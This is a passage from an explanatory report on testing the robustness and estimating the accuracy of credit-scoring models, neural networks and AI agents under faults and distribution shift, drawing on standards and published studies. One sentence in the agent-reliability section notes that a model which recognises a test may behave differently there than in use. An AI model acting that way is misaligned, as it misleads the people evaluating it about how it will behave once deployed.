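The draft belongs to the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, empirical and formal methods. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the series for being generic and covering only neural networks. Many lenders use other kinds of models, but the three categories apply to those as well.

Statistical methods draw conclusions from a sample of tests. If a lender damages 3,000 forms at random and none causes a failure, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such forms would cause one. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The conclusion holds only for forms damaged in the same way and at the same rates.

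Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. A lender might have its loan officers use the new system alongside the old one for a month and investigate every case that looks odd. Such a trial can uncover problems that nobody thought to simulate, but it can't measure the failure rate under conditions that didn't occur that month.

Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in some range. According to the *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2* page of BSI, the British standards body, they are attractive because there are far too many inputs to test each one, and a neural network's performance on some inputs may not be representative of its performance on others.

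The usual formal property is a local guarantee that no form x′ within a chosen distance ε of an applicant's form x leads to a different decision. If distance means the largest change in any one field, the guarantee covers every combination of errors in which each field is off by at most ε.

For a simple scoring formula, the proof takes one line. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the fields,

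s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the lender rejects anyone whose score reaches a cut-off. If every field may change by up to ε, the score can change by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). An applicant whose score is further than that from the cut-off is safe from all such errors. Say the weights are −0.6 for income, 0.9 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments, with each field measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely applicants differ), and ε is 0.05. The score can then move by at most 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10. Someone 0.15 below the cut-off has the guarantee. Someone 0.08 below it doesn't, because small errors in all three fields at once could lead to a rejection.

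Neural networks need more complex methods. One that AESIA describes replaces the single input with a box containing all permitted variations, then follows the box through the network layer by layer. The box has to be large enough to cover every possible result, so it can become much larger than the true range of outputs. The method may then fail to prove a guarantee that holds. AESIA also warns that tables mixing numbers, symbols and text may rule out formal methods. Lenders' files are usually tables of this kind, so lenders may be unable to use these methods. In AESIA's worked example of a system that ranks employees for promotion, the provider can't devise a suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical methods instead.

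A local guarantee also covers only small errors. If the standard deviation of income is €20,000, an ε of 0.05 covers errors of up to €1,000. Entering €3,000 instead of €36,000 is an error of €33,000.

Even errors within that limit can do a lot of damage if they all push the model towards a wrong answer. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network on credit data, then used a standard attack method to shift each alterable field by up to 0.05 standardised units in the direction calculated to increase the model's error most for each borrower. The AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, a loss of about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and the expected loss on the loans rose by about 5%.

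Baviskar's figure is better read as a warning about how much damage a small ε can allow than as a forecast. The attack uses each borrower's true outcome to make future defaulters look safer and everyone else look riskier. Typing errors don't depend on who will default, and applicants who cheat all push their own scores in the same direction, so both should harm the ranking less than the attack did.

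### A proof that covers every borrower

The local guarantee cannot hold for every applicant in any useful model. If the model accepts some people and rejects others, somebody will be close enough to the cut-off for a small change in their input to change the decision. A global guarantee, which holds for all inputs, therefore has to be about something other than the decision staying the same.

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, proves a guarantee for a model that reads a borrower's monthly exposures, such as the balance owed or how far payments are behind. If one history is at least as high as another in every month, its risk score is at least as high too. Tan notes that regulated lenders require this property, called monotonicity, however accurate the model is.

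The basic model carries two numbers from month to month. One is a running total in which older months gradually fade, and the other is the worst month so far:

eₜ = αeₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the exposure in month t, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the effect of past months fades. The functions g₁ and g₂ can take many shapes, but they never decrease as exposure rises. The final score is F(e, m), which never decreases as e or m rises.

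The proof compares two borrowers month by month, where the second has at least as much exposure as the first in every month. If the second borrower's e was at least as high last month, it is still at least as high after both values are multiplied by α, because α is positive. This month's addition is also at least as large, so e is at least as high this month and, by repetition, in every later month. The same reasoning works for m, because the larger of two numbers can't fall when either of them rises. F then preserves the order.

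For example, let α be 0.5, let g₁ and g₂ leave the exposure unchanged, and let F add e and m. Monthly exposures of 2, 4 and 1 give e = 3.5 and m = 4, for a score of 7.5. Raising the last month's exposure from 1 to 3 increases e to 5.5 and leaves m at 4, for a score of 9.5.

A developer can easily lose the guarantee, for example by making the model forget the past faster when recent exposure is high. Suppose a borrower has an e of 10. After a month with no exposure, the model keeps 90% of it, which gives 9. After a month with an exposure of 1, it keeps only 50% and adds the 1, which gives 6, so the borrower looks safer with more debt. Tan proves that the guarantee still holds if the rate of forgetting depends in any way on outside data, such as the unemployment rate, because those data aren't part of the borrower's history.

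Tan also tested the property by raising one input at a time and recording whether the score moved the wrong way. On credit-card data from American Express, this never happened with the constrained models. With an unconstrained model that had 188 input columns, it happened in 9.1% to 15.2% of trials, depending on the test. However, the unconstrained model scored 0.783 on the accuracy measure Tan used, about 0.014 higher than a model that used only the columns with a clear direction, all of them constrained.

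Monotonicity helps predict the effects of some faults. If a model's risk score never falls when income falls, then entering a monthly income as a yearly one cannot make an applicant look safer. The lender knows, without running a test, that this mistake can cause wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. The same would be true of a missing income if the lender treated it as the lowest possible one. This would penalize honest applicants who skip the question, so the lender might prefer to ask them for the figure.

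But the proof doesn't show whether the predicted default rates are right. Tan also used mortgage records from Fannie Mae, an American company that buys home loans from lenders. Of the loans made in 2004, 1.3% fell at least 90 days behind during the two years that the model had to predict, compared with 9.8% of those made in 2007. A model that gave every borrower the same risk, whether 1.3% or 9.8%, would satisfy the theorem, because a constant score never falls. The theorem holds for every possible borrower in every possible economy because it only concerns how scores compare with one another. Only the loan records could show how well Tan's model ranked borrowers in that crisis.

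### Language models and agents

Unlike a scoring formula, a language model may give different outputs for the same input. An agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as databases and web searches to carry out tasks, may also take different steps each time. Testers therefore have to measure how much the results vary before they inject any faults.

Suppose a lender's agent reads income figures from applicants' documents and gets 90% of the documents right. If a loan file has eight documents and the errors are independent, the agent has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting the whole file right.

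An agent's chance of succeeding repeatedly on the same task depends heavily on whether its failures are independent from run to run. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs, but one has a 90% chance on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. On a randomly chosen task, the first agent has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and the second has a 90% chance. Running each task only once can't distinguish the two agents, though the second is much easier to manage because the lender can find out which documents it can't read and give those to a person.

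In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, after earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

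| What changed | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five runs of each task | Low consistency in all models |
| Wording of the task | Five rewordings, with typing errors and abbreviations | Large differences between models |
| Tools that fail | 20% chance of a fault at each call, of seven types | Little loss for most models |
| Format of data and tools | Renamed fields, different date formats | Little loss for most models |

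The researchers measured consistency by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaging the scores over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, and so do five failures, because the score measures consistency rather than ability. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. For models with a temperature setting, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, the researchers set it to zero. The remaining variation in those models came from sources a user can't control, such as rounding and server load.

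Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, while accuracy rose steadily.

Rewording did the most harm on GAIA. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, and a slightly different reading of the request still leads to one of them. On GAIA, a different reading can start a different web search, and later steps build on the results. An agent that passes a rewording test on a narrow task could therefore still be sensitive to rewording on an open-ended one.

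Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures well but do worse when the phrasing changes. Their method may explain part of this. In their fault-injection code, the software around the tool makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees an error. These attempts have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). With faults in 20% of calls, an agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls, and about four in five runs of a ten-call task would contain no errors. The high recovery scores therefore come from a fairly gentle test. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their faults are only a subset of those agents meet in practice, and exclude changes such as a new version of a tool's interface.

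Rare disasters are especially hard to measure with small samples. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of methods, reports that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that the choice of agent can change with the tasks sampled, their difficulty and the judge that marks them. If an agent ran 26 tasks five times each without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, even if all 130 runs counted as independent. At that rate, a lender whose agent handled 10,000 files a year would face about 230 disasters annually.

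If a model can recognise a test, it may also behave differently there than in use, and the result is then a weaker guide.

### Faults that nobody listed

A perturbation test covers only the faults on its list. If the lender never thinks to test for monthly incomes entered as annual ones, its model can pass every test and still reject well-paid applicants from the first day. ISO/IEC's draft states that the relevant circumstances cannot be listed exhaustively, because they depend so much on how people use the system.

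Developers can add to the list from records of past failures. The draft describes this as a bottom-up approach, in which developers use data on failures in the field to identify kinds of disturbance they hadn't known about. It also recommends a final assessment when a system retires, partly to help the designers of its replacement. A lender could search its old complaints, its corrections to forms and the credit bureau's notices about changed codes. But these records contain only the faults that somebody noticed. An applicant whom the model rejects because of a misread income may just go to another lender, and the fault then goes unrecorded.

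A second approach is to list the effects of faults instead of their causes. In AESIA's promotion example, the provider combines data from several sources, and information could be missing for too many reasons to list. The provider therefore assumes that any employee's record may be incomplete. The system alerts staff to employees whose records contain less information than average, and it can produce an alternative ranking using estimates of the missing information. This works whether the cause was a failed transfer, a changed code or a clerk's mistake.

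Computers can also generate faults at random, including combinations that nobody would think of. Suppose a form has 20 fields and each can go wrong in five ways. That makes 100 single faults, 4,750 pairs in different fields and 142,500 triples. A scoring formula can process all of these quickly, but an agent would take far longer. At ten minutes per run, the limit that Rabanser and colleagues set for a GAIA task, the triples alone could take 990 days if run one after another. Rabanser and colleagues list random test generation for agents among the problems that still need research, along with how to define adequate coverage.

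Testers who introduce random faults need a rule for judging the results, because they haven't worked out the right answer for each fault in advance. If a fault leaves the applicant's real circumstances unchanged, they can compare the new score with the original. For other changes, they can check a general property such as monotonicity. For example, adding a debt should never lower the risk score, whatever else is on the form.

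A lender can use logs and random generation to cover most of the ways a form can be wrong. Neither method produces a case where the form is correct but the borrower defaults because the local factory has closed. ISO/IEC's draft includes a method for changed conditions, which compares performance on a dataset from normal conditions with performance on one from abnormal conditions. The lender can't use this method because its data covers only six good years.

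## Estimating accuracy on new data before outcomes are known

A lender can often get application forms filled in under new conditions long before it learns who repaid. Suppose it plans to lend in a neighbouring country. It has old loans from home with known outcomes (labelled data), and a broker across the border sends it 1,000 recent forms without outcomes. A hospital considering buying a system for reading chest X-rays is in a similar position if it has thousands of images but no agreed diagnoses. Before using a model, both want to know how often it would be wrong.

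As the split of the error showed, estimating accuracy from forms alone requires an assumption about how features relate to outcomes. The minimum strength of that assumption is known exactly.

### Two worlds with identical forms

Suppose the form's only question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. The model predicts default for everyone who answers yes and repayment for everyone else. Of 1,000 old borrowers, 100 had missed a payment, and 60 of them defaulted. Of the other 900, 40 defaulted. The model was wrong about 40 people in each group, or 80 in total, an error rate of 8%. In the new country, 200 of the 1,000 applicants answer yes.

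This may be a covariate shift, in which the mix of answers changes but people with the same answer default at the same rate as at home. If so, the lender can reweight its old borrowers to match the new mix. Of the 200 people who answered yes, 120 would default and 80 wouldn't. Of the other 800, about 36 would default. The model predicts default only for people who answered yes, so it would be wrong about roughly 116 of the 1,000, an estimated error of 11.6%.

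The change may instead be a label shift in the strict sense, with more defaulters who otherwise resemble the old ones. Then, as at home, 60% of defaulters and 40 of every 900 people who repay have missed a payment. Only a default rate of 28% produces 200 yes answers, and the error rate is then 14.4%.

| | Home | New country, covariate shift | New country, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who missed a payment | 100 | 200 | 200 |
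| Defaulters among them | 60 | 120 | 168 |
| Defaulters among the others | 40 | 36 | 112 |
| All defaulters | 100 | 156 | 280 |
| Error | 8.0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |

The lender would see the same forms in both worlds, and even a million more wouldn't help it tell which world it was in. The error differs by almost three points between the two worlds, but the number of defaults differs by much more, and that difference could decide whether the lender should enter the country.

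In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. They prove more generally that, unless something further is known about the model, its accuracy on the new data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible link between features and outcomes. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

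To see why, suppose the assumptions leave two possible links between forms and default, A and B. Suppose also that a model predicts default for every form whose default rate is higher under A than under B, and repayment for every other form. The model is more accurate under A than under B, but the forms are the same in both cases, so nobody can calculate its accuracy from them. Another model might be equally accurate under both links, but the lender could not know that its own model was.

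The impossibility theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues concerned building a good model for new conditions. Garg and colleagues showed that measuring an existing model's accuracy under such conditions is, in general, no easier, because both tasks require the same missing information.

New data may look different because of a fault in the data rather than a real change in behaviour. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If the records show less listening, customers may have lost interest, or the software may have failed to match some of them to their listening history and filled the gap with zeros. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the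 share of predicted cancellations that are real with the share of real cancellations that the model predicts. One method reweights the old customers to resemble the new ones. The other pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old record's outcome, assuming that only the recorded features have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Pairing with old records |
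|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lose their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds, but otherwise does worse than assuming the score hasn't changed. When both changes occurred together, assuming no change in the score was the best of the three options.

Leest and colleagues generally improved their estimates by recording what happened inside the data system, such as which matches failed, and reproducing those faults on old labelled data. A lender could use such records to distinguish a broken data feed from a real change in its applicants. But the records don't show whether applicants with the same habits as before are now more or less likely to repay.

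### Using the model's own confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to that answer. If it estimates a 20% risk of default, it predicts repayment with 80% confidence. The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on labelled old cases that were not part of its training data, and note its confidence in each answer.
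2. Count the wrong answers.
3. Set a threshold so that the number of cases below it equals the number of wrong answers.
4. Run the model on the new cases. The share that falls below the threshold is the predicted error.

Suppose the lender's full model, which uses the whole form, gets 80 of 1,000 old cases wrong, again an error of 8%. The lender sorts these cases by the model's confidence. The 80th lowest has a confidence of 0.71 and the 81st has 0.72, so the lender puts the threshold between them. Of the 1,000 new forms, 150 have a confidence below the threshold, so the predicted error is 15%.

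The 80 old cases below the threshold may not be the same cases as the 80 mistakes. For example, 35 of them might be wrong and 45 right, which would leave 45 mistakes above the threshold, where the model was confident. The method would then count 45 right answers as errors and miss 45 real errors, so its total would still be 80. On new data, the estimate is correct only if these two kinds of error are again equal in number.

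This assumption is stronger than it may look, because it implies that when a model gives more uncertain answers, its confident answers also become less reliable. Suppose 65 of the 150 uncertain answers in the new country are wrong, about the same share as at home. For the total to reach 150 errors, 85 of the 850 confident answers must also be wrong, which means their error rate has doubled from about 5% to 10%. If that rate had stayed at 5%, the true overall error rate would have been 10.7%.

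This seems to be roughly true for many image classifiers. Garg and colleagues compared their method with one that reweights the old error rates at each level of confidence, which is close to the calculation that gave 10.7%. On naturally different versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the reweighting estimates of accuracy were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, while those from the best version of their method were off by 0.8. That version was off by 2.7 points on satellite images from later years and by 1.6 on product reviews from new customers.

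The estimates were much less accurate when the new data contained kinds of things missing from the training data. In one set of tests on animal images, the average error was 4.2 points when the test images showed the same kinds of animals as the training images, and 11.4 points when they showed new kinds within the same categories. In a test on objects, the average error rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points. For the lender, the equivalent is the delivery riders it has never lent to, whom the model might score with complete but unjustified confidence.

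Garg and colleagues proved that the method works in a simple setting with two features. One feature is always reliable, while the other usually indicates the correct answer, but only by coincidence. The model makes mistakes when the two features conflict, and it also has low confidence in those cases. If the second feature matches the correct answer less often in the new data, mistakes and low-confidence cases increase at the same rate, so the estimate stays correct. But if the reliable feature has a narrower range in the new data, the method can overestimate accuracy.

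Now suppose a recession hits the new country just after the broker has collected the forms. The model turns out to be wrong on 75 of the 150 uncertain answers and 165 of the 850 confident ones, so its true error is 24%. The estimate is still 15%, and would be even if every borrower defaulted, because the model calculates its confidence from the forms, which have not changed.

The method estimates a model's error rate, which lenders seldom need. The error rate of a yes-or-no credit model is usually close to the default rate, so estimating it provides no evidence about whether the model still ranks applicants correctly. The method doesn't produce an AUC, which would measure that ranking.

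### Accuracy on the line

A second line of work began when Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical formulas to large neural networks, for *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data like its training data against its accuracy on data from different conditions. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, even though models with the same accuracy on the first kind of data could have differed on the second.

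The line appears most clearly on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The step from 97% to 98% is therefore larger than the step from 50% to 51%, which suits the data because the last few mistakes are the hardest to remove.

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a new set of similar photographs, the fit (R²) was 0.997. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it was 0.984. The second result is encouraging because the test images differ in time as well as place. However, a recession doesn't change whether a satellite image shows a school, but it may mean that a loan application that would once have come from a good borrower now comes from a bad one.

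Even when models' accuracies on old and new data fall along a line, accuracy on the new data can be far lower. The loss is predictable from the old accuracy, and models that are more accurate on the old data are also more accurate on the new data. But drawing the line requires measuring accuracy under the new conditions, which can't be done without known outcomes.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate neural networks' accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers. It measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer. When the networks' accuracy on new data was linearly related to their accuracy on old data, agreement between pairs followed a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore train several networks, fit the agreement line using unlabelled data, and use it to predict each network's accuracy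 on new data from its accuracy on old data.

| Change in conditions | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: fit (R²) | Agreement: slope | Agreement: fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected like the old (ImageNet) | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| New photographs, collected like the old (CIFAR-10) | 0.77 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
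| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.70 | 0.738 | 0.41 | 0.424 |
| Cancer tissue from a new hospital | 0.37 | 0.263 | 0.38 | 0.226 |

For the ImageNet row, Baek and colleagues' agreement line is 0.972z − 0.274, where z is the old accuracy on the probit scale. A network with 80% accuracy on the old photographs has a z of 0.84, so the line gives 0.54, or about 71% accuracy on the new ones. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 69%. Where the linear relationship held, the average error was 2 percentage points or less.

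Baek and colleagues acknowledge that there was no obvious reason to expect this match. It also seems limited to neural networks. For other kinds of models, such as linear formulas and random forests (collections of decision trees), agreement may follow a line with a different slope, so it can't be used to predict accuracy, which rules the method out for many credit models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

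A developer can detect some unreliable estimates by checking whether agreement between models follows a line, but this check misses changes that leave the application forms as they were. In the bottom two rows of the table, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line, so a developer could notice the problem before trusting the estimate. But if the same people apply and more of them default, every pair of models agrees exactly as often as before, so the agreement line stays straight even though every model's accuracy changes.

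### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues already found exceptions in their own tests. On tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at a new one, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. A hospital that bought the model with the best test score could have ended up with a very good system or a useless one. The hospitals used different stains and imaging methods, which probably explains much of the difference.

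Evidence from tabular data is more relevant to lenders. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on old and new data across 15 tasks and 19 types of model. WhyShift found only a weak relationship between the two when the main change was in how inputs relate to outcomes (concept shift).

Much of that difference could come from pooling the tasks. Suppose three models score 90%, 91% and 92% on the old data of an easy task and 85%, 84% and 83% on the new data. On a hard task, they score 70%, 71% and 72% on the old data and 65%, 64% and 63% on the new. The correlation over all six points is 0.99, yet on each task the best model on the old data is the worst on the new. A pooled correlation mainly shows that tasks that were easy on the old data are also easy on the new data. A lender is choosing among models for a single task,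 so the fit within a task is the better guide.

TableShift also finds that a model's accuracy on the old data and the change in the overall outcome rate together explain about 99% of the variation in its accuracy on new data. The four tasks furthest from the trend are those whose outcome rates changed most. One of them is predicting repayment of home-equity loans, which borrowers secure on their houses. On this task, the accuracy of a well-tuned standard model fell by 22.6 percentage points between borrowers at different levels of estimated risk. A lender that knew next year's default rate could perhaps predict its model's accuracy quite well, but the default rate is the main thing that a recession makes uncertain.

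Errors in the old data's outcomes can reverse the usual positive relationship between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately mislabelled some training images and trained networks until they had memorised all the images. The old data also contained a shortcut, such as a link between region and building type in satellite images, that was weaker or absent in the new data. Under these conditions, networks with higher accuracy on the old data were less accurate on the new data. When training stopped before the networks had memorised the mislabelled images, the relationship was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels.

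A flexible model can memorise a borrower wrongly recorded as a defaulter only by using something unusual about that borrower, such as a rare combination of postcode and phone type. These irrelevant details do little harm while they vary at random, but their effects can add up when conditions move many of them at once. Suppose an applicant is 1 point on the right side of the cut-off and the model gives each of 50 irrelevant fields a weight of 0.05. If every field moves by half a unit in the wrong direction, the score moves by 50 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the decision flips. With ten such fields, the score would move by only 0.25. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument. They also find that more data can make the problem worse, because a larger dataset with the same rate of mislabelling contains more mistakes to memorise.

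The satellite experiment used a noise level of 50%, far above what a competent lender should have in its records. The result is a reason to check loan outcomes and limit memorisation, but it doesn't show that credit models commonly behave this way.

Two later papers question whether the line is as common as it seemed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it is partly an artefact of the choice of test data, since popular benchmarks leave out shifts in which a shortcut that used to help becomes harmful. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the pooling problem also occurs within single datasets. They searched the new data for coherent groups of cases in which the line does not hold, and in some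 benchmarks these groups were large. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high.

This search needs the right answers for the new cases, so it can expose the problem only once outcomes are known. A hospital with only unlabelled images would see a reassuring average and couldn't tell which patients the model did poorly on.

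*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison so far, tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured how well a method's scores ranked the models by their true accuracy on the new data. A result of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a reversed ranking. The paper counted a method as effective if its result was above 0.7.

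| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with added blur, noise and fog | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Cancer tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Hair colour, tested on blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, tested on ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

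The methods did well on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had mostly tested. They also did well on new backgrounds, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the change there is mainly a covariate shift. In the hair-colour data, most blond people in the training photographs are women, so models tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. The confidence method misses these mistakes because it counts every prediction above its threshold as correct. On the tissue slides, a hospital that chose its model by agreement would have tended to choose a bad one.

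Of the study's 29 datasets, 27 contain images and two contain text. None is tabular, so the study is only indirect evidence about loans. It does give strong reason not to treat a good result on damaged photographs as proof that a method works elsewhere.

New methods continue to gain reliability by relying on more assumptions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, a 2026 radar study, includes an estimator that compares a detector's answers with the mix of outcomes in its training data. Most of the estimator's errors are below 10 percentage points, and they don't grow as the mix of answers moves away from the training mix. The fixed reference makes the estimates stable, but a lender that used training data from six good years as its reference would build the old default rate into its estimate of the model's accuracy in a recession.

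### Forms that nobody has filled in yet

A provider preparing for a new hospital or country can test its assumptions before release by having a small sample of local data labelled. For example, the hospital could ask radiologists to label 200 randomly chosen images. If the system were wrong on 30, the estimated error rate would be 15%, give or take about 5 points, without any assumption about how the hospital's images differ from the training data. This estimate is rough, but it would show whether an estimate from unlabelled data was badly wrong.

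An expert can often find out whether an X-rayed patient already has the disease, but the lender can't buy labels in the same way because applicants for a five-year loan haven't yet repaid or defaulted. The lender could make a few hundred trial loans in the new country and wait a year or two, or get records from a local lender whose loans have already ended in repayment or default.

The lender can't yet collect application forms from a future recession. The people who will apply after the layoffs still have their jobs, and their forms will depend on which employers close, how much people have borrowed by then and which other lenders have stopped lending. If the lender applies average thresholded confidence to this month's applications at home, it will get an error of about 8%, because it set the threshold to produce that figure. The forms it needs will arrive only once a recession begins,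 when the model will already be in use.

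## What past recessions and price shocks did to trained models

Before releasing a model, a lender can test how it would have performed in a past recession. In an out-of-time test, developers train a model on cases from one period and test it on cases from a later period whose outcomes they now know. If the training loans come from a boom and the test loans from the slump that followed, the test approximates how the model would perform if a recession followed its release. A lender whose own records cover only six good years has to use someone else's records for this test.

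### Ranking borrowers through the housing crash

The mortgage records Tan used to test monotone models cover the American housing crash, so they allow a test of this kind. Tan's baseline model is a collection of decision trees. It uses application details, such as the credit score, and six summaries of the first 12 months of payments, such as how far behind the borrower has fallen. It then predicts whether the borrower will be at least 90 days behind at some point in the next 24 months. The share of loans that were this far behind rose from 1.3% for loans made in 2004 to 9.8% for those made in 2007, and was down to 0.4% for those made in 2010.

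Tan trained a model on loans from 2004 and 2005, left out 2006, and tested it on crisis loans from 2007 to 2009, where its AUC was 0.857. The same kind of model had an AUC of 0.885 when Tan trained and tested it on a random mix of loans from different years. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the first model kept about 93% of the second model's advantage over guessing. This loss of about 7% is mild compared with that of the online retailer's models, which lost more than a fifth of their advantage after a single discount offer.

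The likely reason is that a payment record means much the same thing in good times and bad. A borrower who is two payments behind after a year is a worse risk than one who has never missed a payment, whatever the unemployment rate. If a crash raises everyone's risk but leaves borrowers in the same order of risk, the AUC can stay about the same, as in the earlier example of a recession that doubled every risk.

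This also limits what the result shows about new applications. A lender deciding whether to make a loan has no payments on that loan to go by, only the application form, and the link between the form and default may well change more in a crash. Tan's test is closer to choosing which existing borrowers to call about arrears.

The test also doesn't show that the model was calibrated. Tan treats the score as a ranking, not a calibrated probability of default, and reports no comparison between the number of defaults the model predicted and the number that occurred. Of the 134,556 crisis loans, 4.4% ended in default. A model could have an AUC of 0.857 on these loans and still predict only a third as many defaults as occurred.

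### Predicting how many borrowers default

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) examines how accurately models predict the number of defaults among millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. The models use only facts known when the lender makes the loan, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Kiefer and Mayock trained a model on each year's loans, used it to predict defaults within 24 months among every other year's loans, and compared the predicted totals with the actual ones.

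The table shows how a model trained on loans from 2006 did on loans made one year later. For the last column, Kiefer and Mayock also gave the model the actual changes in local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. No lender could have had these figures in advance, so the column shows how much perfect economic forecasts would have helped.

| Per 1,000 loans made in 2007 | Actual defaults | Predicted defaults | Predicted with perfect economic forecasts |
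|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to buy a house | 118 | 74 | 104 |
| Loans to replace an earlier mortgage | 121 | 58 | 82 |

The model missed 37% of the defaults on purchase loans and about half of those on refinancing loans. With perfect economic forecasts, it still missed 12% and 32%. So a lender that knew exactly how bad the recession would be could still have set aside far too little money for bad loans, because it didn't know how borrowers would react.

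Errors in the other direction can be even larger. A model trained on purchase loans from 2007 overpredicted defaults in all other years, by 12% for loans made in 2008 and by 363% for those made in 2015. A lender that kept using it after the crash would have turned away many people who would have repaid. Forecasts were much better in quieter times. A model trained on purchase loans from 2012 was off by at most 20% for loans made in the next four years.

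Kiefer and Mayock trace part of the problem to house prices. A borrower who takes out a loan for 99% of a house's value and later loses her job can sell the house and repay the loan if prices have risen, but a sale won't cover the debt if they have fallen. Among purchase loans from 2007, those for more than 99% of the house's value were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than otherwise similar loans for less than 60%. Among purchase loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points.

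The same pattern appeared in a survey that returned to the same American households every two years. Around 2000, an extra 10 points of debt relative to the house's value raised a household's chance of owing more than the house was worth two years later by about 1 percentage point. For households that answered in 2009, the same extra debt raised the chance by 5.3 points. This is a concept shift with an identifiable missing feature, the future price of the house.

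Random forests, which can fit almost any pattern in their training data, typically did worse than a standard statistical formula on periods outside that data, even with perfect economic forecasts. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the formula's predictions more stable but had little effect on the random forests.

### Adding economic data to the model

Lenders can give a model the latest published economic figures, though not perfect forecasts. Tan tried this with the unemployment rate and the change in house prices over the previous year. Adding these figures as plain inputs to the decision trees lowered the AUC by 0.002 on the crisis loans but raised it by 0.017 in the test on mixed years.

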